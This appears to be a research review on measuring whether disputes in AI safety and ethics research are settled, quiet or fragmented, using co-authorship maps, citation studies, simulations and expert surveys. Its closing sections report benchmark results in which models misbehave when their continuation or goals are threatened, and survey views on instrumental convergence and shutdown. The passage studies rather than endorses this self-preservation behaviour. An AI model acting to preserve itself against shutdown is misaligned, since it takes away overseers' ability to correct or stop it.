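The co-authorship and text results are compatible because they measure different things. People choose co-authors largely from those they work with, were trained by or meet at conferences. These ties change slowly, but researchers can change topics as soon as a new product comes out. For example, a law school team might test whether a chatbot treats dialects fairly, while a company team tests whether it will explain how to make a nerve agent. The two teams may write very similar abstracts even if they never meet.

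They may also still disagree about which of the two tests deserves more money. Neither abstract is likely to mention this disagreement, so it won't affect the similarity score. It won't affect co-authorship much either, because people who disagree about priorities can still write a paper together on something else, and those who agree may work in different countries. Both maps could therefore look the same for years after everyone in the two fields had agreed on how to divide resources.

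To find out whether the disagreement has narrowed, researchers would have to record what people say about priorities, by asking them or by reading papers that take a position. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh have begun to record the positions that papers take.

### Four modes of engagement

They distinguish four ways in which a paper can relate to the other field, and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna read the full texts and score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. The first, engagement, is how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. The second, integration, is how far it brings their concerns together. They could not get the full text of 19 papers, which leaves 3,536:

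| Mode | What it involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Attacking or discrediting the other field | 32 |
| Disengagement | Not dealing with the other field's positions | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Acknowledging the other field's concerns but keeping to a separate agenda | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Facing the disagreements and looking for joint work | 59 |

More than 95 per cent of the papers are disengaged, and fewer than one in a hundred are confrontational. Confrontation is more common in ethics papers, while coexistence and bridging are more common in safety papers. This might be because ethics researchers feel they are losing attention and so have more reason to complain. But the two sets of papers come from different kinds of sources, so the comparison between fields is rough.

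Shared subject matter does not count as engagement in the scoring. For example, the model was instructed to give an ethics paper about alignment training the lowest engagement score unless the paper addresses safety as a field. The texts can therefore converge even while nearly all the papers ignore the other side.

However, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to engage, and the score can't detect a refusal. A paper on measuring fairness in bank loans will count as disengaged if it doesn't mention AI safety, even though there is no particular reason for it to do so. Most of the 3,373 papers are probably like this, which makes them evidence of a division of labour. The dispute would be fragmented if many papers took a position on priorities and ignored what the other side had written about them. To count those papers, an analyst would first have to identify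 the ones that take a position.

Readers can also easily mistake coexistence for agreement. A paper that lists both bias and loss of control in its introduction but studies only one of them still increases the measured text similarity between the two fields. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out that such arrangements can help build coalitions but also let people avoid the hard questions.

The count of 32 confrontational papers certainly understates the hostility, and someone who read only the papers might think the two fields had hardly noticed each other. According to *Measuring the Machine*, the argument also takes place on social media, at conferences, in the press and in public wagers. The remarks by Tegmark and Hinton came from a broadcast and a magazine. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that their collection may also miss discussion on forums such as LessWrong.

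Researchers disagree about whether the gap needs closing. Roytburg and Miller want shared benchmarks, joint conference tracks and papers that combine methods from both fields. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also favour work on shared problems, but they doubt that merging the communities or their philosophies is feasible or even desirable, because separate groups can pursue ideas that a forced merger would dilute.

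The case for contact between the two fields is strongest where both make claims about the same thing. Silva and Oduro found several papers reporting that toxic-language filters, and training meant to make models safer, work badly for some users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers were framed and published as ethics research. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the harm in the language of safety. If a safety researcher reports that a filter works and an ethics researcher reports that it fails for certain speakers, at least one of those claims needs qualifying.

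## How can a settled subfield be told from a quiet or fragmented one?

The number of papers published on a question each year is hard to interpret, especially when it falls. If output on the test for lying drops by more than half, researchers may have answered the question, or they may have abandoned it because a grant ended or a newer subject looked more promising. They may also be as busy as ever but using another name for the subject, posting results on forums that databases don't index, or working for a company that doesn't publish its results. The fall may also be false, like the apparent decline in alignment papers after 2019.

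Names change quickly in a young field. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests how language models behave when, among other things, something threatens their continued existence or their goals. Earlier writers on AI risk would have called this self-preservation, but the benchmark's name for the wider problem is "agentic misalignment", so a search of titles for the older term would miss it. One name can also cover several questions. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that a measure can promote alignment in one sense and be counterproductive in another. The number of papers on "alignment" could therefore hold steady while work on one of those questions stopped.

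An analyst can check most of these explanations. If researchers renamed the question, searching full texts for the claim should find papers that a title search missed. If they moved to forums, their names will appear there. If they gave up, their newer papers will be about something else. Research inside a company may leave no public trace, so the analyst has to ask the company, which may not answer.

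If researchers have answered the question, later papers should rely on the answer. They may not cite a source for it, though, so citation counts can miss this reliance.

### Ideas that no longer need a citation

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. Few physicists who write about general relativity cite Einstein's 1915 paper, even though they are still interested in the theory.

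Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024), in *Hidden citations obscure true impact in science*, used the full texts of physics papers to measure how often papers mention an idea without citing the work that introduced it. Their program looked for catchphrases that point to particular founding papers, such as "quantum discord". If a paper used the catchphrase but cited none of the founding papers, they counted a hidden citation. They found 343 topics with hidden citations. On average, founding papers had 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation, a burst of very fast expansion in the early universe, had 8.8, although the team calls its figures for individual papers provisional.

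The chance that a paper mentioning a topic also cited its source fell by about 20 per cent over 20 years, and it was lowest for the topics that physicists mentioned most. Many of the citations went instead to reviews, books and later applications. In around 60 per cent of hidden citations, the paper cited something that cited the founding work, so an analyst who follows citations for two steps instead of one can recover many of the missing links.

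The trend is less regular in other subjects. *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation* (McCain, 2012) covers 1,040 articles that used the phrase "evolutionarily stable strategies", a concept from biology. When McCain checked only the database records, the share of articles that didn't cite the concept's originator rose to a peak of 62 per cent in 2002. When McCain checked the passages where the phrase appeared, and set aside articles that cited someone else for it, the shares were lower and had no clear pattern. *Assessing obliteration by incorporation in a full-text database*, a separate McCain study of "bounded rationality", an idea about the limits of human decision-making, found that uncited use averaged 33 per cent, again with no trend. More than 90 per cent of those articles didn't have the phrase in their database records, so a search of the records would have missed them.

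Mentioning an idea without citing its source is good evidence that the idea is familiar, but weaker evidence that people accept it. Some prominent cosmologists reject inflation, and they too can mention it without citing the 1981 paper. For a disputed claim, the analyst has to check whether authors who omit the citation are asserting the claim or only mentioning it.

### When attention collapses

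The largest study of subfields in decline, *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2025), followed 28,504 biomedical subfields containing nearly 1.9 million papers. Each subfield consisted of one paper by an elite scientist and the articles that the PubMed database lists as similar to it.

They defined collapse by citations, not by output. For each year, they took the number of citations a subfield received and subtracted the number from two years earlier. They then compared this change with the subfield's own history:

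z = (change − average change) / standard deviation of the changes

Suppose a subfield usually gains 10 citations over two years, with a standard deviation of 30. If it loses 80, its z-score is (−80 − 10) / 30 = −3. A drop counted as a collapse only if its z-score was below −2.64, as it was for the worst 0.5 per cent of changes. The average z-score after the drop also had to be negative, which ruled out a single bad year followed by a recovery. By this definition, 4,480 subfields collapsed, or about one in six.

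Kang and colleagues asked whether a subfield's readership could predict its collapse. They trained two sets of embeddings. One placed papers close together if their authors belonged to the same circle of collaborators, and the other if the papers had similar medical subject headings. A subfield had low diffusion if the papers citing it were, on average, close to its own papers.

Subfields with low diffusion were more likely to collapse. When diffusion was measured by collaborators, a drop from one standard deviation above average to one below raised the odds of collapse by 74 per cent. For diffusion measured by subject matter, the published estimate implies a rise of about 50 per cent. Both figures allow for the subfield's age, size, growth and citation record. Even so, 77.5 per cent of subfields in the bottom tenth for social diffusion had not collapsed by age 20, compared with 90.9 per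 cent of those in the top tenth.

The team's main example is a 2002 paper on stem cells in the heart from Piero Anversa's laboratory. The paper received 55 per cent of its citations in its first five years, and its citations never spread to more distant groups. Other researchers couldn't replicate the laboratory's findings, and in 2018 Harvard Medical School and an affiliated hospital recommended retracting more than 30 papers because of falsified or fabricated data. Researchers with sound results on heart regeneration suffered too. But this was an extreme case, and across all the subfields a retraction notice did not significantly predict collapse.

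*The Structure of Knowledge Diffusion in Sciences and Consequences* (Kang, 2024) reports that authors who published in a subfield in the year it collapsed, or in the two years before, had written on average 3.0 fewer papers than earlier entrants five years after the collapse, and 4.8 fewer after ten. Kang suggests that a collapse may damage careers, but the comparison doesn't adjust for seniority, and the earlier entrants may have written more because they had larger laboratories. Research on the subjects also continued. In 83 per cent of collapsed subfields, later papers acknowledged new grants, with a median of six by the end of 2019.

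None of this shows why researchers lost interest. A subfield could collapse because its main claim was false, because everyone accepted the answer, or because a better technique arrived. Obliteration by incorporation is probably too slow to cause many of these collapses by itself, since a loss of 20 per cent over 20 years is gradual. It could still make a settled subfield look weaker than it is.

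A subfield's low use by outsiders also needs to be compared with what is normal in other fields. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas* (2026) found that new ideas have spread much less beyond their original fields over the past four decades, and linked this to more technical language. An alignment subfield that few outsiders cite may therefore be no more isolated than most of modern science.

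### What each state predicts

Settled, quiet and fragmented disputes should each show a different combination of signs. The predictions below follow from the definitions of the three states, and the last column gives the evidence for them.

| Evidence | Settled | Quiet | Fragmented | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Falls, or moves to follow-up questions | Falls | Holds steady or grows on each side | No. Kang and colleagues studied falls in citations, whatever their cause |
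| Use by outsiders | Wide, often without a citation | Narrow or shrinking | Each side has its own users | Partly. Narrow use precedes collapse in biomedicine, and Meng and colleagues measured uncited use in physics |
| Links between groups | Former opponents cite a common core | Few new links, because there are few new papers | Fewer than chance would produce | Partly. Shwed and Bearman's eight cases included six already accepted claims |
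| Negative citations | Rare, and mostly brief dismissals | Few in number, but a similar share | Rare between the sides | No. Researchers have measured rates, but not by state |
| Authors' movements | Towards questions that build on the answer | Towards unrelated subjects | Few people change sides or work with the other | No. Kang counted authors' later papers, not their subjects |
| Reviews and textbooks | Give one answer as fact | Call the question open, or omit it | Give different answers depending on who wrote them | Only in comparisons between disciplines |

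Nobody has tested all six predictions against disputes whose states were known independently. Until someone does, the table is a list of things to look for, and an analyst shouldn't turn it into a score.

Comparisons between disciplines suggest some signs of consensus, but these are hard to apply to AI safety. In *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, Fanelli and Glänzel (2013) sampled nearly 29,000 papers from 12 disciplines. They expected papers in fields with more consensus to have more authors, fewer pages, and fewer and newer references, and to share more of those references with each other. On most measures, biology fell between the physical and social sciences, as predicted. But machine-learning conferences limit the length of papers, so a short paper there doesn't indicate agreement.

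The age of references is also a poor guide to whether a subfield is settled. Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016) note in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* that an early measure based on reference age turned out to depend on how fast a literature was growing. A fast-growing field like AI safety will cite recent work whether or not its members agree.

Evans and colleagues also cite the sociologist Stephen Cole, who in 1983 found signs of agreement in the core knowledge taught to undergraduates but few differences between physics and the social sciences at the research frontier. Researchers in a healthy science may argue constantly about new results, so an analyst who sees an argument at the frontier should check whether it concerns the original proposition or a new question that arose after researchers accepted that proposition.

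### Does fragmentation slow agreement?

Two groups that ignore each other will probably take longer to agree. This is hard to test in real fields because few questions have a known answer and nobody can assign scientists to rival schools. *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress* (Balietti, Mäs and Helbing, 2015) tested it in a simulation.

Their model has 100 scientists, each with a view represented by a point on a flat surface. The true answer is at the centre, though none of the scientists knows this. Each scientist also has an "approach", the direction and speed at which their view is moving. At every step, two rules apply:

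change in view = (truth − view) / τ + approach + noise

new approach = (1 − α) × own approach + α × average approach of scientists within distance R

The first term pulls everyone towards the truth, as experimental results might, and a larger τ (tau) makes the pull weaker. α (alpha) is the strength of social influence, between 0 and 1. R, the radius of influence, is how much two scientists' views can differ before they ignore each other. Scientists whose views are 0.05 apart influence each other when R is 0.3 but not when it is 0.03.

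When the radius was 0.15 or more, the scientists almost always reached a consensus close to the truth within 2,000 steps. When it was 0.03, they split into schools. They formed about 30 clusters on average when social influence was very weak (α = 0.01) and about 16 when it was somewhat stronger (α = 0.1).

To separate cause from effect, Balietti and colleagues started the scientists in between 1 and 15 clusters, all at the same distance from the truth, and measured how long 75 per cent of them took to come within 0.05 of it. More initial clusters meant a longer wait when the radius was small, but the delay was much smaller when the radius was large. In a separate test, starting closer to the truth made almost no difference to the number of clusters later on. In this model, fragmentation therefore slows progress, but a lack of progress doesn't cause fragmentation.

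There were exceptions when the radius was small. If social influence was also very weak, the scientists never reached the 75 per cent mark, even if they all started in one cluster. Complete agreement also took longer when they started in one cluster than when they started in two to five, because anyone who drifted away from the only group had no other group to join.

A map may show how far apart groups of researchers are, but not whether they respond to each other. This matters because groups that start far apart can still converge quickly if their members respond to people with different views. To find out whether they do, an analyst has to check whether anyone changes their views after reading the other side's results.

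Balietti and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions need testing on real fields. Their model assumes that each question has one right answer, that this answer pulls everyone in the same way, and that the pull grows with distance from it. The last assumption seems optimistic about how readily people who are badly wrong will correct themselves. Some questions about future AI systems also offer very little evidence to draw researchers towards an answer. In the model, this corresponds to a large τ, which leads to more fragmentation and slower progress.

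Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that the more closely scientists work together, the less their agreement adds to what we should believe. People who share data, methods and collaborators can all make the same mistake. Similarly, Kang found that clinical trials by researchers who were close in the co-authorship network had more similar results, and that distant researchers were more likely to challenge a statistically significant finding. If two groups that had worked separately both concluded that the test for lying fails, that would be better evidence than the same conclusion from two groups that had shared everything.

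### An invented example

Three invented subfields each start with 200 papers a year and two camps of equal size. Researchers in the first ask whether a test for lying works, those in the second whether a filter blocks dangerous requests, and those in the third whether outside audits find hidden flaws in models. Five years later, output on the test and the filter has fallen to 80 papers a year each, while output on audits is still 200. The figures below are also invented, and the arrows run from the first year to the last.

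| Measure | Test for lying | Filter | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 200 → 80 | 200 → 80 | 200 → 200 |
| Outside papers a year that rely on an answer | 40 → 250 | 40 → 15 | 40 → 50 |
| Share of citations that cross between the camps | 30% → 45% | 30% → 30% | 30% → 4% |
| Share of citing sentences that dispute the cited work | 4% → 0.5% | 4% → 4% | 4% → 1% |
| Where 100 of the first year's authors are now | 15 on the question, 60 on follow-up work, 25 elsewhere | 20 on the question, 5 on follow-up work, 75 elsewhere | 85 on the question, 5 on follow-up work, 10 elsewhere |
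| The ten latest reviews | 9 say it fails, 1 calls the question open | 1 says it works, 1 says it fails, 8 call the question open | 5 say they work, 5 say they don't |

The other rows distinguish the test from the filter, which output alone can't do. The question about the test looks settled because outsiders now rely on an answer to it, most of its early researchers have moved on to problems that follow from that answer, and nine out of ten reviews agree on it. The dispute about the filter is quiet, since most of the people who worked on it have gone elsewhere, outsiders make little use of their results, and reviewers still call the question open.

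The audit researchers are fragmented. Only 4 per cent of their citations cross between the two camps, compared with about 50 per cent if they ignored the camps when choosing what to cite. With camps of equal size, that gives a modularity of 0.96 − 0.5 = 0.46, up from 0.2 five years earlier. A division of labour could produce the same score, but here the reviews from the two camps give opposite answers. Someone would still have to read the reviews to check that they mean the same thing by "work".

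In the audit research, the share of disputing sentences fell from 4 per cent to 1 because researchers have stopped mentioning each other. The share fell similarly for the test, where researchers had reached agreement, so an analyst who looked only for criticism would wrongly conclude that the audit researchers had agreed too.

Real disputes will rarely be this clear. Outsiders may rely on a false claim because it is convenient, reviewers may all come from one camp, and authors may change subject for financial reasons. The content of the reviews is probably the most reliable sign, if people from both camps wrote them.

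### Two sentences in a hundred

The table also gives exact shares for disputing sentences, but an analyst would have to estimate these from a sample. If the analyst read 100 of the sentences that cite work on the filter and found two that dispute it, the estimate would be 2 per cent, but the true rate could easily be much lower or higher.

For two disputing sentences in a sample of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2 per cent to 7 per cent. At a true rate of 0.24 per cent, a sample of that size would contain two or more disputing sentences only 2.5 per cent of the time, and at 7.0 per cent it would contain two or fewer equally rarely. The interval includes both the 0.5 per cent rate of the settled dispute and the 4 per cent rate of the quiet one, so this sample isn't enough to tell which kind of dispute it came from.

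Changes over time are also hard to detect. If the true rate of disputing sentences stayed at 3 per cent, two samples of 100 sentences would still differ by at least two disputing sentences about half the time. A drop from four in 100 one year to two in 100 another could therefore easily be chance.

A larger sample would narrow the interval. With 20 disputing sentences in 1,000, it would run from about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent, which would rule out both 0.5 and 4 per cent. But if each of the 80 papers a year on the filter had two sentences about the disputed claim, collecting 1,000 would take more than six years, and the state of the dispute could change in that time. Even then, the interval would be too narrow, because sentences from the same author are not independent and one critic could write all 20.

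For a small dispute, it makes more sense to read every paper and list who holds which position than to estimate a rate. Eighty papers take a few weeks to read, or much less if a language model finds the relevant passages.

### Will advanced AI systems try to preserve themselves?

A real dispute in alignment is whether sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to preserve themselves and gather resources, almost whatever their final goals are. Proponents argue that a system built to cure a disease can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. The same applies to a system built to make money or prove theorems. This idea is called instrumental convergence because very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Opponents expect future systems to be tools with no drives of their own, which people can turn off if they misbehave.

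A research summary called *Instrumental Convergence* traces the idea to work by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. It also describes a 2021 proof by Turner and colleagues that, in most environments, optimal policies tend to seek power. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the proof concerns policies that are optimal for their goals. Much of the dispute is about whether the systems that companies train resemble those policies.

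Recent experiments partly support each side. *AM-Bench* tested ten leading models in 35 scenarios. Grok 4.20 misbehaved in 36.3 per cent of cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 33.1 per cent, while the GPT models had moderately low rates. Threats to a model's continuation or goals tended to produce more misbehaviour than other threats. But when the researchers removed both the threat and the opportunity to act on it, the rate fell to nearly zero, and they concluded that such misbehaviour does not arise spontaneously.

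Sceptics can rightly point to that last result, and believers can rightly reply that instrumental convergence never predicted that a system would resist a shutdown nobody had threatened. It would be more revealing to know whether the models acted to achieve their goals or because they had read many stories about AI systems that fight back, but we can't tell from the misbehaviour rates.

The six kinds of evidence in the table give an incomplete picture:

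- **Output:** Researchers are still producing new experiments, so the question is not quiet. A count would have to include "agentic misalignment" and other newer names.
- **Use by outsiders:** A count of citations to Omohundro or Bostrom would miss papers that use the idea without naming a source. There is no published count of these.
- **Links between groups:** Kirchner and colleagues' map placed foundational work some way from work on trained systems, but it measured wording. Someone would need to count citations between the believers and the sceptics.
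- **Negative citations:** Much of the argument is in forum posts and comments, which the available studies of citing sentences don't cover.
- **Authors' movements:** Nobody has traced where the people who argued about the idea went next.
- **Reviews:** The research summary calls instrumental convergence one of the most fundamental insights in AI safety research, which is how people write about a settled claim. But it is a summary from inside the field.

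On this evidence, safety researchers seem to treat the general idea as settled but are still investigating its application to real systems. The papers can't show whether the wider AI profession agrees, since most AI researchers have never written about it.

### What a survey adds

Surveys can reach those people. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Overall, 51 per cent agreed with the statement that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs".

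| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers' average answer on self-preservation falls short of "agree", although Field describes instrumental convergence as broadly accepted among them and the research summary gives the same impression. Their average is only about a third of a point above everyone else's, and the groups differ far more over whether people could turn a dangerous system off. If these answers are representative, an analyst who mapped the dispute over self-preservation would miss the main disagreement.

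The safety researchers in Field's survey may well not be representative. Each of their averages is a whole number of sevenths (3.71 is 26/7, for example), so the averages probably come from only seven people. With a group that small, a gap of a third of a point could easily be chance. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship, and by Duede and Evans's argument, agreement among people who work together is weaker evidence. The overall sample may also be skewed, because Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, and those who answered may have had stronger views than those who didn't.

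The wording may also explain the lukewarm answers. Someone who accepts instrumental convergence could object to "spontaneously", because on that view the drive follows from the system's goals. They would then rate the statement lower despite believing most of what it was meant to test.

The survey does a good job of showing how many people haven't considered the question. According to Field's detailed results, 63 per cent of the experts, and 70 per cent of the academics, had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (The abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of it, which is incompatible with those results.) People who have never met an argument haven't rejected it, so the 51 per cent is a mixture of considered opinions and first reactions rather than an even split in a debate that everyone has followed.

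Whether an idea counts as settled depends on who is competent to judge it. An idea may be close to settled if only safety researchers are, but not if all machine-learning researchers are. Limiting the judges to specialists can overstate agreement, because people who find an argument unconvincing are less likely to specialise in it.

Surveys can create artificial groups as easily as clustering programs can. According to Field, experts see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. The evidence is a network of correlations between survey answers, and some of those correlations may be as weak as 0.25. At that strength, one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Such a network could also arise if people's views varied continuously rather than falling into two groups.

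Other surveys of the field have had problems with definitions. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* asked forum readers to respond to statements that a panel of 15 alignment researchers had already answered. One reader replied that his answers could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on what the terms meant. Another had to change an answer considerably after a comment explained the question's intended meaning. The panel included the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo, and a different organiser might have defined "alignment researcher" more narrowly.

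What respondents have just read can also affect their answers. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* suggested that memos circulated for the same event might have influenced the responses. Someone replied that many attendees had probably filled in the survey before engaging with the memos, but admitted to not having the full data.

Surveys are most useful for telling a settled dispute from a quiet one, because surveyors can ask people who have stopped publishing what they now think. In the dispute over self-preservation, a surveyor could describe a specific kind of system and a specific threat to it, ask whether the system would resist, and collect written reasons. Asking the same people the same question every year would show whether anyone had changed their mind, and their reasons would show whether an experiment had persuaded them or they had merely learned what the question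 meant.
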